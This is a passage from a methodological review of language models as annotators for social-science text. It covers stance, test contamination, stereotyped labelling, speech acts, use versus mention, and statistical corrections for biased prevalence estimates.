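RoBERTa's lead in the Reddit study seems to conflict with the German benchmark, where the small trained classifier did much worse than the prompted models on stance. Both classifiers had only a few hundred training examples, so the difference may be in the labels, as with sentiment and genre. A prompted model can apply "supportive" and "opposed" from general knowledge, but a definition of belief that includes anger at billionaires is an annotation convention, which a classifier can learn from a few hundred examples.

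Griswold and colleagues test this more directly by fine-tuning large and small models on the same data. For each candidate, they trained the models on 200 user tweets scored by humans. Tuned GPT-4o outperformed its untuned version and was the best model throughout. For stance on Biden, it improved most on tweets that name both candidates, where a model has to keep two opposite stances apart, but this may not be true for Trump. Showing GPT-4o examples in the prompt or asking it to reason step by step also helped, but less than tuning. The same 200 examples did not significantly improve the small models on user tweets, and one may have got worse.

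They also tried training labels that required no hand-scoring. They assumed that members of Congress support their own party's candidate and oppose the other one, which gave them about 3,500 training tweets on Biden and 9,600 on Trump. Training on these tweets made one small model, DeBERTa, significantly better at scoring ordinary users' tweets, though hand-scored tweets had not helped it. A small model may therefore benefit more from thousands of rough labels than from 200 careful ones. GPT-4o also improved, but less than it did with the hand-scored tweets.

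However, the party labels contain only full support and full opposition, so models trained on them gave nearly every tweet an extreme score, even where the human coders had seen a mild preference. A researcher who wants to know how strongly people feel would have to pay for the human scores. Griswold and colleagues used only one split of the data into training and test sets because tuning the GPT models was expensive, so the exact size of the gains is uncertain.

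### Test data the model has seen

A model can score well on a benchmark because it saw the answers in training. *Can we trust the evaluation on ChatGPT?* (Aiyappa, An and colleagues, 2023) was an early paper on this problem and used stance detection as its case study. OpenAI kept ChatGPT closed and continued to update it, so outsiders had no good way to check whether the model had already seen a public test.

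Stance benchmarks are particularly at risk of ending up in training data because many consist of old tweets stored in public files with their labels. Researchers can add to this risk by pasting test items into a chat window, since the company may use them to train its next model. This is one reason Törnberg advises against labelling data that way. A model may therefore score higher on an old benchmark because it has improved, or only because its training data included the test items.

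How much this matters depends on whether the leaked material reveals the answer. Törnberg's test is vulnerable even if nobody published his 500 tweets with party labels, because American politicians posted them publicly under their own names in 2020, well before GPT-4's release. If GPT-4 had memorized who wrote a tweet, it could identify the party without interpreting the text. Törnberg doesn't mention this among the study's limitations, though he ran a comparable analysis on randomly chosen users, whose party isn't public knowledge, to check that performance was similar.

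Memory probably doesn't fully explain GPT-4's results. It did worst on Swedish politicians, who rarely discuss politics on Twitter. If it mostly recognised authors, an uninformative tweet would be no harder than a partisan one. But Swedish tweets may also be rarer in its training data, so this is only weak evidence.

The German benchmark is less likely to be contaminated. Puschmann and Meyer say the models have certainly not seen their data. That is too strong a claim for the articles, which appeared in 2022 and 2023, but training on an article would not reveal how five coders voted on one of its paragraphs. Lee and colleagues had not yet released their labels when they ran their tests. The most impressive result here, GPT-4's 93%, therefore comes from the test with the most serious contamination risk, while the more modest results come from cleaner data.

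Researchers can reduce the risk by testing a model only on posts written after its training data ends and keeping the labels private. *CoreEval*, a 2025 paper, proposes one way to automate building test sets that resist contamination.

### Guessing from the writer's group

When a text doesn't make its writer's view clear, a model can guess it from the kind of person who seems to have written the text. In Törnberg's test, one tweet for Down Syndrome Awareness Month said that people with the condition play a vital role in their communities. Two of the three experts and eight of the ten crowd workers guessed that a Democrat wrote it. GPT-4 correctly answered Republican and explained that Republicans sometimes connect such messages with opposition to abortion.

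The model had been prompted to guess, and this was a good guess about the writer's party. But if the task were to label the tweet's stance on abortion, the right label would be "neither", because the tweet doesn't mention abortion. A model that answered "against" would be attributing a typical Republican view to the writer. Many such labels would be true of the writers, but they would still be inferred from group membership, and a researcher who counted them would partly be measuring what the model associates with Republicans.

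Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025), in *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?*, looked for this kind of error in GPT-3.5 and four small open models. They sorted posts by dialect or by how simply they were written, and compared posts that really took the same stance:

gap = P(model finds the stance | group A) − P(model finds the stance | other groups).

A gap of zero means that the model recognises, say, opposition to marijuana equally often in simply written and more complex posts. For Mistral 7B, the gap reached −0.4 on simply written posts against marijuana, which means it recognised opposition far less often in these than in more complex posts. GPT-3.5 and FLAN-T5, a small model from Google, had the same tendency. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B also too often classified complex posts as opposing gay rights.

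The marijuana result rests on very little data. The dataset has 626 posts on the topic, of which 71% are in favour. If simple posts are as common among the rest as in the whole dataset, only about twenty are both simple and opposed. A gap of 0.4 would be surprising as pure chance even so, but a few oddly worded posts could account for much of it. Mistral also gave no clear answer on about 15% of the posts in this dataset, and an evasive answer counts as a missed stance. (Stance labels on abortion can also drift towards neutral, as a later section explains.)

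The evidence on dialect is weaker still. Dubreuil and colleagues state in their abstract that models associate African American English with opposition to Trump, but their results show only a small effect of this kind, and only in FLAN-T5. They used 339 tweets that a program had classified as African American English, spread over three politicians and two stances. With so few tweets, chance alone would produce average gaps of around 0.05, and the reported averages for the five models range from 0.04 to 0.09.

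Even the clearer results don't prove that the models' labels reflect stereotypes about people who write simply, because simple posts may be harder to interpret for other reasons, such as relying more on the post they reply to. A better test would be to write the same argument in plain and elaborate versions, or in two dialects, and check whether the label changes. All five models are old, so the test would be worth running on current ones.

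Such guessing can distort the evidence about a group even when most of the guesses are right. Suppose that 80% of a group opposes a measure, and that half of its members' texts make their stance clear while the other half don't. A model reads the clear texts correctly and labels all the unclear ones "against". Its accuracy is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90,

which looks excellent. But it also reports that 90% of the group is opposed (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1), so the dissenting share falls from 20% to 10%. Half of the people who disagree with their own group have disappeared from the data.

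## Speech acts and quoted speech

Stance labels don't record what a writer is doing with a sentence. "This fee is a disgrace" expresses opposition to a parking fee whether the writer is complaining to the council or repeating what a shopkeeper told her, but only the complaint is good evidence that she dislikes the fee. Speech-act labels can record this difference if the label set distinguishes complaints from quoted speech and the annotator applies the labels correctly.

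### Units, labels and indirect acts

A researcher first has to decide how much text each label covers. A whole post is usually too much, since its writer can thank somebody, ask a question and refuse an offer in the same post. Yuan, De Kock and Leckie (2026), in *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting*, split online discussions into sentences and let an annotator model give each sentence several labels. A post then gets every label given to any of its sentences. Na and Feng (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Automated Deductive Coding of Dialogue Data*, gave each turn of speech in students' group work one speech act label.

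Even a single sentence can be too long to annotate as one unit. One TED speaker says that biologists get furious over a remark the speaker makes, because there is "absolutely no evidence" for life beyond Earth. One student annotator labelled only the fury and another only the emphatic "absolutely", so each missed half of the sentence. Splitting it into clauses would have helped, but shorter units give annotators less of the context they need.

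The researcher also needs a list of speech acts. Many lists go back to Searle's five classes. Assertives commit the speaker to something being true, directives try to get the hearer to do something, and commissives commit the speaker to a future action. Expressives express a state of mind such as gratitude or regret, and declarations bring about what they state, as in "You're fired". Linguists have catalogued over 300 speech-act verbs, which is too many for a prompt. Yuan and colleagues cut them to 50 by merging verbs with similar meanings and dropping rare ones, then added an "other" label. Na and Feng needed only six acts for their students: asking, answering, offering a thought unprompted, agreeing, agreeing with an addition, and disagreeing.

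To catch indirect acts, Yuan and colleagues included the preceding reply in the prompt and told the model to look for figurative language, indirectness and covert aggression. They asked it to label the act that listeners would probably perceive. This suits their goal of predicting when a discussion will turn hostile, because people react to what they think somebody meant. But like labels for perceived sarcasm, these labels don't establish what the writer meant.

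Rewriting an utterance to add context can also change its speech act. Na and Feng had GPT-4o rewrite each turn of speech to make it more complete, and it turned one student's single word, "validate", into "I think validation is about applying". The rewrite may well have the topic right, but it is plainly an opinion, while the original could have been a question or an answer. It is safer to leave the text unchanged and provide the context alongside it.

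### One sentence in two taxonomies

Yuan and colleagues give an example, from a heated exchange, that begins "Yeah, you're right, you should definitely be able to redefine terms". The literal meaning is that the writer agrees with the other person, but in context the annotator model labelled the sentence as disagreeing and criticising.

| Reading | Labels in the fine taxonomy | Classes in the coarse taxonomy |
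|---|---|---|
| Literal | agree | assertive |
| Sarcastic | disagree, criticise | assertive, expressive |

"Agree" and "disagree" are both assertives. If one annotator chose only "agree" for a sentence and another chose only "disagree", their labels would match under the coarse taxonomy, even though they had understood the sentence in opposite ways.

The same thing happens with "Nobody should have to work", the example from the first section, which the diarist asserts and the reporter quotes. The fine taxonomy has a label for each act, but it puts "quote" under assertives, with "state" and "claim". This is partly reasonable, because the reporter does assert that somebody said the words. But the coarse class doesn't record that she isn't vouching for the words themselves.

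Even the fine taxonomy has no suitable label for what the novelist and the user in a role-play are doing, because none of its 50 verbs means pretending to assert. An annotator would have to choose "other" or label the character's act. Labeling the character's act would make the diary, the news report, the novel and the role-play all count as assertive, although they are very different evidence of what their writers value.

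### Agreement over 51 labels and over five

In August 2026, Yuan and colleagues reported how well their annotator, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, agreed with one author's labels for 85 sentences. The sentences came from 30 randomly chosen responses, ten each from Wikipedia talk pages, Reddit's ChangeMyView forum and GitHub. Kappa was 0.53 over the 51 fine labels and 0.88 over five coarse classes, in which "other" replaced declarations.

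This check used only 85 sentences, so each kappa has a margin of error of about 0.1 either way, and perhaps more because sentences from the same response aren't independent. Each fine label has fewer than two sentences on average, so the check can't show whether the model recognises any particular act. With only one human labeller, it also can't show how well two people would agree using this list. Yuan and colleagues compare their result with human agreement in an older study that used a shorter list.

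The significance tests in the paper allow a rough estimate of how often the labels matched before the correction for chance. They suggest that chance agreement was about 3% for the fine labels and 46% for the coarse classes, which gives raw agreement of

0.03 + 0.53 × 0.97 = 0.54 for the fine labels, and

0.46 + 0.88 × 0.54 = 0.94 for the coarse classes.

So in roughly four cases out of ten, the model and the person chose different acts from the same class. The estimate is loose because a sentence could have several labels, but it shows how much disagreement can remain when kappa is 0.88.

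Some of those disagreements are probably harmless, such as those between "state" and "inform". Others might be between "state" and "quote", but the score counts both kinds equally. Labelling every quotation "state" would not lower a model's agreement on the coarse taxonomy, and if 3% of the sentences were quotations, it would lower raw agreement on the fine taxonomy by only three points. A researcher who needs to identify quotations therefore has to collect enough of them to compute precision and recall for that label alone.

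Coarser labels can be adequate for other purposes. When Yuan and colleagues merged their 51 labels into 18, the macro-F1 of hostility forecasts changed by at most 1.6 points on the site that supplied the training data. A quarrel may be about as likely to follow a stated objection as an insistent one.

Na and Feng's results also look better in aggregate than label by label. GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and a DeepSeek model agreed with the human labels on the six acts with kappas of 0.85 to 0.86 and accuracies of about 90%. But macro-F1 was only 0.56 to 0.57, so the models must have done badly on some of the rarer acts. They agreed less with the human labels for what the group was working on, such as planning or exploring a concept, with kappas of 0.52 to 0.59. Two human researchers agreed with each other at 0.99 on both sets of labels.

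### Complaints, boasts and apologies

Tests of a single speech act avoid some of these problems because there is only one label to get right. In *Navigating Prompt Complexity for Zero-Shot Classification*, Mu, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA-OA, an open model with 30 billion parameters, on tweets. GPT-3.5 Turbo recognised complaints with 89.7% accuracy, and a fine-tuned BERT classifier with 89.4%. This is effectively a tie, since the test had only 690 tweets and 89.7% is the best result from five prompts. Putting the instruction before the tweet instead of after it accounts for nearly five percentage points of GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy.

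In their text, Mu and colleagues give GPT-3.5 Turbo's macro-F1 on sarcasm as 62.1, but their results table lists scores of up to 65.8. Both figures are higher than the classifier's 58.4, though none of the three is good.

LLaMA-OA's results on bragging show that a model can have high accuracy while rarely detecting the act. With label descriptions in the prompt, its accuracy was 88.4%, higher than any of GPT-3.5 Turbo's. But 88.3% of the tweets contained no bragging, so a program that always answered "not bragging" would have been about as accurate. That program's macro-F1 would have been 46.9, compared with 48.2 for LLaMA-OA. LLaMA-OA and GPT-3.5 Turbo are now more than three years old, and newer models may not default to "no act" in this way. Comparing a model's accuracy with the share of the most common label is an easy way to check for this problem.

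Apologies contain more cues for an annotator, because English has a few standard ways of making them. In *Assessing the potential of LLM-assisted annotation for corpus-based pragmatics and discourse analysis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2023) had the Bing chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, mark the parts of English apologies. F1 ranged from 89.7% for the person who receives the apology to 99.95% for the apologising expression. Overall, the chatbot did slightly worse than a human coder. The version published in 2024 also reports that GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5.

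These tags describe how an apology is built, not whether the writer regrets anything. "We are deeply sorry for the delay" has the same parts in a form letter as in a letter from someone who deeply regrets the delay. "I'm so sorry you feel that way" also has most of the parts, though many readers would deny that it's an apology. High scores on the structure of apologies therefore provide almost no evidence about sincerity.

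### Moral judgments and feelings

People often express values by evaluating something, as when they call a rule unfair or a nurse brave. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (July 2026), Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues tested how well people and models recognise such language in TED talks. Annotators first decided whether a sentence evaluates anything and, if it did, chose among Affect (the speaker's feelings), Judgement (people's behaviour or character) and Appreciation (the quality of things). One experienced researcher provided the reference labels for 440 sentences, and 24 linguistics students also labelled the talks.

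Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large and a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters had macro-F1 scores of 0.65 to 0.68 when judging whether a sentence evaluates anything. Their alpha with the researcher was 0.30 to 0.35. The students' alpha was 0.38 with one another, and 0.30 when Imamovic and colleagues included the researcher. The models were therefore close to the students, whose own agreement was low.

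The three kinds of evaluation gave very different results:

| Kind | Models' recall | Models' F1 | Alpha, model and researcher | Alpha, students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affect | 0.84–0.90 | 0.73–0.74 | 0.37–0.47 | 0.23 |
| Appreciation | 0.38–0.54 | 0.42–0.49 | 0.30–0.33 | 0.20 |
| Judgement | 0.16–0.22 | 0.26–0.32 | 0.23–0.33 | 0.19 |

The models missed about four fifths of the sentences the researcher labelled Judgement, and labelled many of them Affect. This is a bad mistake in a study of values, because it treats "what they did was unfair" as a report that the speaker is upset. Macro-F1 across the kinds was 0.48 to 0.52 when each sentence had one correct kind, and 0.29 to 0.40 when it could have several.

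The models agreed with the researcher more than the students agreed with one another. The students' agreement is an undemanding standard, since none of them was a native speaker of English and they didn't discuss their disagreements. This part of the test also wasn't strictly zero-shot, because the models' prompt listed typical words for each kind. In a preliminary test, Qwen had scored 0.49 with that prompt and 0.24 with a zero-shot one.

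Fine-tuning Qwen on part of the researcher's labels raised its F1 on evaluative sentences from 0.69 to 0.77, but its F1 on Affect fell from 0.74 to 0.17. Unlike the original model, the tuned one could assign several kinds to the same sentence, which may explain part of the drop. The training set was also tiny.

Some of the students' errors concerned whose attitude a sentence expressed. One speaker mentioned people who "just didn't really like the music", and a student labelled this Affect, although the instructions covered only the speaker's own feelings.

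### Quoting a view to reject it

Philosophers distinguish using words from mentioning them. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas", while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it. Someone who repeats a claim to dispute it also mentions it, and an annotator that overlooks this will attribute to her the view she rejects.

Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested whether models can tell use from mention in hateful posts, false claims about vaccines, and replies to both. A typical reply says that it's inaccurate to call a vaccine an experimental gene therapy. With a zero-shot prompt that defined the two labels, GPT-4 mislabeled 20.0% of the replies to hate speech and 23.4% of the replies to misinformation as use. It mislabeled only about 4% of the original posts as mention. GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to make the opposite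 error, labeling half of the misinformation posts as mention.

GPT-4's errors matter most when the majority of people who repeat a phrase reject it. If 1,000 posts contain a hateful phrase and 900 of them quote it to object, only 100 use the phrase rather than quote it. At the error rates for hate speech, GPT-4 would label about 276 posts as using it.

Mistaking mention for use also affects other labels. GPT-4 classified 8.9% of the replies to hate speech as hateful and 10.2% of the replies to misinformation as misinformation. Across both sets, it applied these labels to 15.8% of the replies in which it had mistaken mention for use and to 4.5% of the others.

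Gligorić and colleagues then added a definition of the distinction to the prompt, with an instruction that mentioning harmful language doesn't make a text harmful. They also tried labelled examples, and a prompt that combined all of this with step-by-step reasoning. The table gives GPT-4's results in percent:

| Prompt | Replies flagged as hate | Real hate caught | Replies flagged as misinformation | Real misinformation caught |
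|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.89 | 80.00 | 10.21 | 91.98 |
| With definition and instruction | 5.41 | 79.81 | 7.33 | 89.57 |
| With examples | 5.02 | 79.81 | 5.28 | 86.09 |
| With all of these and reasoning | 1.55 | 77.61 | 4.18 | 89.57 |

The full prompt cut false flags by more than half on both tasks, while the share of real cases caught fell by two or three points. The reported reductions are consistent with wrongly flagged replies falling from 23 to 4 for hate speech and from 149 to 61 for misinformation, so the gain is unlikely to be chance. Only the second row is zero-shot, and its gains are smaller. These figures cover only the hate and misinformation labels, so they don't show how much the prompt would improve the use-or-mention label.

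GPT-4 wrongly flagged replies with quotation marks more often than replies without them (29% against 7% for hate speech, and 25% against 10% for misinformation). Judging from the percentages, only seven of the hate-speech replies seem to have had quotation marks, so that comparison is very weak. Gligorić and colleagues think that people who quote word for word tend to repeat harsher language, which triggers the flag.

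The models seemed to detect disagreement more easily when it was strong. They usually recognised it in replies with words like "fake" or "lying", but more often misclassified replies with words like "please" and "correct". If this pattern holds more widely, people who reject a view politely are more likely to be mislabelled as its supporters than people who reject it rudely.

This also suggests that a model could do well on the test by detecting disagreement, without working out whose words are whose, because every mention belongs to a reply that opposes the original post. A reporter who quotes a speech neutrally gives no such cue, nor does someone who quotes a line she agrees with. The results therefore apply to quoting something in order to reject it, and may be too optimistic for neutral quotation. However, GPT-4 is an old model, and current ones may make far fewer of these errors. Without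 a human baseline, it's also unclear how many of the replies would have misled people.

### Whose value a statement expresses

None of these studies required an annotator to decide whether a statement of values was the writer's own, a character's, a quotation or a performance. This is the most relevant label for anyone who wants to use people's writing to learn what they value.

The use-or-mention test comes closest, since it separates a writer's own view from one she quotes and rejects. The tests on fiction can help identify characters' speech, but they mostly label whole texts or passages, and a novelist may put an essay in her own voice between two chapters of dialogue. The irony tests cover one kind of performance. The belief and fact-check labels in the Reddit study also overlap with the distinction, but the study counts public outrage as belief. The kappa of 0.88 is almost no evidence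 either way, because the coarse classes merge asserting with quoting.

Combining these labels would compound their errors. If a model identified whether a sentence expresses a value, whose value it is and whether the writer is sincere, each with 90% accuracy and independent errors, it would get all three right for about 73% of sentences. The TED talk results suggest that accuracy on the first label would be well below 90%. A program that kept only sentences labelled Judgement would discard most moral judgments before identifying who was making them.

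A direct test wouldn't be hard to build. Researchers could collect value statements whose status is clear from where they appeared, such as quotations from named speakers in news reports, dialogue from obscure novels, signed opinion columns, and role-play logs that include the opening message. They could place the same sentence in each of these settings, so that a model couldn't rely on wording alone, and score each label separately. The source would establish whether a statement is quoted or fictional, but researchers would still have to ask a columnist whether she believes what she wrote.

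## Errors that lean one way and the estimates they distort

Many researchers label a corpus only to estimate a proportion, such as the share of posts that are satirical, or to make a comparison, such as whether one forum contains more hate speech than another. The direction of an annotator's mistakes, as well as their number, affects how much they distort these estimates.

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random error from systematic error. Random error follows no pattern and comes from things like ambiguous texts. Systematic error is consistent and predictable, as when a model regularly gives higher scores than people do. Random errors don't cancel out for rare labels, even in a large corpus, because far more texts can wrongly gain the label than wrongly lose it.

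### From error rates to a wrong total

Let p be the true prevalence of a label, m the miss rate (the share of texts with the label that the annotator overlooks) and f the false-alarm rate (the share of other texts that it wrongly labels). The annotator finds a share 1 − m of the texts that carry the label and adds a share f of the rest, so the prevalence it reports is

q = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f.

Suppose 2% of a corpus is satire and an annotator mislabels 5% of the satirical texts and 5% of the others. It labels 0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.068, or 6.8%, of the corpus as satire. This is more than three times the true share, even though the error rate is the same for both classes. The sarcasm rate discussed in an earlier section, which rose from 5% to 52%, is a more extreme case.

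The estimated total is correct only when false alarms and misses are equal in number. This requires (1 − p)f = pm, where p is the true share of texts in the category, f is the false-alarm rate and m is the miss rate. For the satire corpus, where p is 0.02, the false-alarm rate would have to be one forty-ninth of the miss rate.

### An audit of three small models

In surveys, some people give the answer that sounds acceptable instead of the accurate one, which is called social-desirability bias. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, looked for something similar in three open models with seven billion parameters each. The models labelled six sets of tweets under four prompts. On hate speech, where the reference labels put the true share at 43% of 500 tweets, the plainest prompt gave these results:

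| Model | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Reported share of hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 0.316 | 0.239 | 43.0% |
| Mistral | 0.051 | 0.604 | 75.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.065 | 0.533 | 70.6% |

The formula reproduces the reported shares. For Zephyr and Mistral it gives

0.43 × 0.684 + 0.57 × 0.239 = 0.430 and

0.43 × 0.949 + 0.57 × 0.604 = 0.752.

Zephyr's total is exactly right by luck. It missed about 68 hateful tweets and wrongly flagged about 68 others, so 136 of its 500 labels were wrong. The errors cancel only because hate speech is so common in this test. In a corpus where 5% of tweets are hateful, Zephyr would label 26% as hateful at the same error rates.

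A more accurate annotator can produce a less accurate total. When Kotte let Zephyr reason before answering, its miss rate fell to 0.202, and the reported share implies that its false-alarm rate also fell slightly, to about 0.22. But the reported share rose to 47.0% because the two kinds of error no longer offset each other. A researcher who chose the prompt with the more accurate total would have picked the one that mislabelled more tweets.

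Kotte calls a model's reluctance to apply a harmful label "leniency" and its overuse of the label "overcorrection". Zephyr was lenient on offensive language, where it missed 73% of the offensive tweets and flagged only 3% of the others. Mistral and Qwen overcorrected on hate speech but not on offensive language, where they missed a larger share of the offensive tweets than they wrongly flagged of the others (31% against 17% for Mistral, 26% against 18% for Qwen). The direction of a model's errors on one label therefore does not reliably predict their direction on another.

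On abortion, all three models leaned the same way. The reference labels put 67.5% of 280 tweets against abortion, 16.4% in favour and 16.1% in neither group. The models found far less opposition and used the neutral label too often. The table gives the percentage of tweets that each model labelled "against":

| Prompt | Zephyr | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 27.9 | 43.9 | 43.9 |
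| Assistant committed to safety and fairness | 25.0 | 37.1 | 46.1 |
| "Deterministic text-classification function" | 28.2 | 38.2 | 47.1 |
| Brief reasoning before the label | 29.6 | 53.9 | 40.7 |

Under the plain prompt, Zephyr must have missed at least 59% of the opposed tweets, and the other two models at least 35%. Errors that are equally likely in both directions can't explain this, because a model with equal miss and false-alarm rates would have to be wrong about two thirds of the time to lower the opposed share from 67.5% to 43.9%.

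The best estimate from any prompt, Mistral's 53.9%, is still almost 14 points too low, and the same kind of prompt lowered Qwen's estimate. Mistral's estimates span 17 points across prompts, so a researcher could report that a majority or a clear minority was opposed, depending on which reasonable-looking prompt she used.

The audit doesn't establish that social desirability is the cause. The instructions name the labels without defining them, so Mistral may apply "hate speech" broadly, and the models may choose "none" when a tweet opposes abortion only indirectly. A literal reading of the label could also explain Sonnet's low score on belief, where refusals were too rare to matter. None of the four prompts added a definition, so a good codebook could still work where they failed.

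Kotte acknowledges most of the study's other limits. The three models differ in base model, training data and later tuning, so the audit can't isolate the effect of any kind of training. The stance result covers one topic on one platform. All three models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and stronger ones may lean less, or differently.

### Wrong conclusions about groups

Comparisons between groups can be safer than totals, because errors that affect both groups equally partly cancel. If m and f are the same in forums A and B, subtracting one formula from the other gives

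q(A) − q(B) = (p(A) − p(B)) × (1 − m − f).

The difference shrinks but keeps its sign, as long as m and f add up to less than 1. With Zephyr's error rates on hate speech, a real gap of 20 points would appear as 9.

But error rates often differ between groups. Suppose that a gardening forum and a politics forum each contain 10% satire, and that the annotator misses a tenth of it in both. If it wrongly flags 5% of sincere posts on the gardening forum and 15% on the politics forum, where people exaggerate more, it will report 13.5% satire for the first and 22.5% for the second. With 1,000 posts from each, this false difference would easily pass a significance test, and collecting more posts would only make it look more certain.

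Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often labels from language models lead to wrong statistical conclusions. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science and had 18 models label the texts with several prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos take right-wing economic positions more often than Labour ones. They ran each test with the reference labels and again with each set of model labels. They counted a conclusion from model labels as wrong if a significant difference appeared with only one of the two sets of labels, or if it changed direction between them.

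| Source of labels | Invented a difference | Missed a difference | Reversed a difference | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The first column covers hypotheses where the reference labels show no significant difference, and the next two cover hypotheses where they show one. The overall risk weights both groups equally. By that measure, the best models led to a wrong conclusion about one time in three, and the smallest model did little better than random labels. The risk ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some models on tasks such as political ideology and issue framing.

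A good accuracy score offered limited protection. On one task, a model and prompt with a weighted F1 of 0.93 still had a 50% risk. Baumann and colleagues tried to predict the errors from the task, the model, the prompt and the strength of the result, but together these factors explained only 15% of the variation. Prompt choices accounted for less than a hundredth of that 15%.

Some of the wrong conclusions involve results near the significance threshold. A result with p = 0.04 under one set of labels and p = 0.06 under the other counts as an error, although a second team of human coders might well have produced the same change. The risk of a wrong conclusion approached 70% near the 0.05 threshold, but it remained substantial for much clearer results.

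Baumann and colleagues also found no correlation between the risk and how well human annotators agreed, and they advise researchers not to treat high human agreement as a reason to automate a task. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it seems. They had removed texts on which annotators disagreed, so for many tasks the remaining labels had an alpha of exactly 1. Removing most of the disagreement would make any link between disagreement and risk hard to find.

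The study's title refers to the opportunity for abuse. By picking a convenient model and prompt from those tested, a dishonest researcher could have produced a false difference for 94% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed, and reversed 68% of the real differences. With only the seven best models to choose from, the figure for false differences was still 70%. Registering the model and prompt in advance prevents this, though an honestly chosen prompt can still give the wrong answer.

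### Tests for replacing annotators

Several statisticians and computer scientists have proposed tests that a model should pass before it replaces human annotators. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes one in which at least three people label the same 50 to 100 texts. The researcher leaves out each person in turn and checks whether the model or that person agrees better with the rest. The model passes if, after a small allowance for its lower cost, it does significantly better than at least half of the people. On nine of the ten datasets, at least one of the six models passed with at least one prompt.

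Large projects rarely have the same people label every text, so Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, draw a few human labels for each text, replace one of them with the model's label and recompute alpha. They repeat this on many random resamples of the texts. By default, a model passes if the researchers can be confident that the swap raises disagreement by no more than a tenth. About 100 texts are often enough for the test. Of 201 pairings of a model with a dataset, 35% passed with a standard prompt that asked for reasoning, and 47% passed when each model used the best of five prompts. The second figure is somewhat inflated because each model had five chances to pass.

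Omar and colleagues recommend their test only where the human annotators' alpha is at least 0.2. The sarcasm ratings discussed earlier, with an alpha of 0.25, would barely qualify.

Passing shows that a model agrees well with the annotators, but its totals can still be wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 texts are satirical. A typical annotator misses 50 of them and wrongly flags 50 others, so her total is correct despite 100 errors. A model finds all 100 but wrongly flags 60 others. It makes fewer errors and would probably pass either test, yet it reports 16% satire instead of 10%. Baumann and colleagues also found that passing the earlier test did not guarantee sound conclusions. Neither test can detect a misreading that the model shares with most annotators.

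### Solving for the true share

If m and f are known, the formula for q can be solved for p:

p = (q − f) / (1 − m − f).

Epidemiologists have long used this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, for imperfect medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models, with error rates estimated from texts that people have also labelled. For Mistral on hate speech, the correction gives (0.752 − 0.604) / 0.345 = 0.43. This necessarily matches the share in the reference labels, because the error rates come from the same tweets.

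In practice, the researcher has only estimates of the error rates, and small mistakes in them can greatly change the corrected share. If she measured Mistral's false-alarm rate on 100 harmless tweets, she could easily be off by five points. An estimate of 0.554 would give a hate speech share of 50%, and an estimate of 0.654 would give 33%. Such mistakes have a larger effect as the divisor, 1 − m − f, approaches zero, where the annotator's labels carry no information.

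The correction can produce impossible rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports four corrected rates for one film catalogue, and three of them are below zero. The estimate of how often the annotator wrongly flagged items in that catalogue was based on only three labels.

Borrowing error rates from another corpus is riskier still. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had models grade two other models' answers to exam questions. On biology, the divisor for one grader was 0.09 with the first model's answers and 0.38 with the second's. When error rates differ this much, applying the same rates to both models could make the worse one appear better with high confidence. Applying error rates measured on news comments to novels carries the same risk.

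A correction may also fail to produce a usable result. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), the corrected difference between two experimental conditions had an interval from −0.146 to +0.197, too wide to support a claim in either direction. More human labels would have narrowed the interval, but the correction would still have assumed that error rates from one set of texts held for another.

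### Combining model labels with a random human sample

A simpler approach avoids estimating m and f. People label a random sample of the corpus, and the researcher uses it to measure how far the model's total is off:

estimate = model's share in the corpus − (model's share in the sample − human share in the sample).

Suppose the model flags 12% of a million posts. In a random sample of those posts, it flags 13% and people flag 5%. Subtracting the 8-point difference from 12% gives an estimate of 4%. This is the simplest case of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed in *Prediction-Powered Inference* for averages, regressions and other quantities. The method gives valid confidence intervals without assumptions about the model's errors. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that it is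 also more precise than solving for p in large samples.

A poor model can still make the estimate worse than the human labels alone would be. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this with a weight λ:

estimate = human share in the sample + λ × (model's share in the corpus − model's share in the sample).

At λ = 1 this is the original method, and at λ = 0 it ignores the model. The data determine the best value of λ. Chen and colleagues give variance formulas that can be used to calculate how much the model contributes. The table assumes a very large corpus with 5% sarcasm and 500 human labels. It gives the number of human labels needed to reach the same precision without a model. The first two rows use error rates from the earlier section on irony.

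| Annotator | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Original method | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023), zero-shot | 0.10 | 0.50 | 92 | 516 |
| Llama 2, fine-tuned | 0.17 | 0.16 | 170 | 579 |
| A hypothetical strong model | 0.05 | 0.01 | 1,990 | 2,280 |

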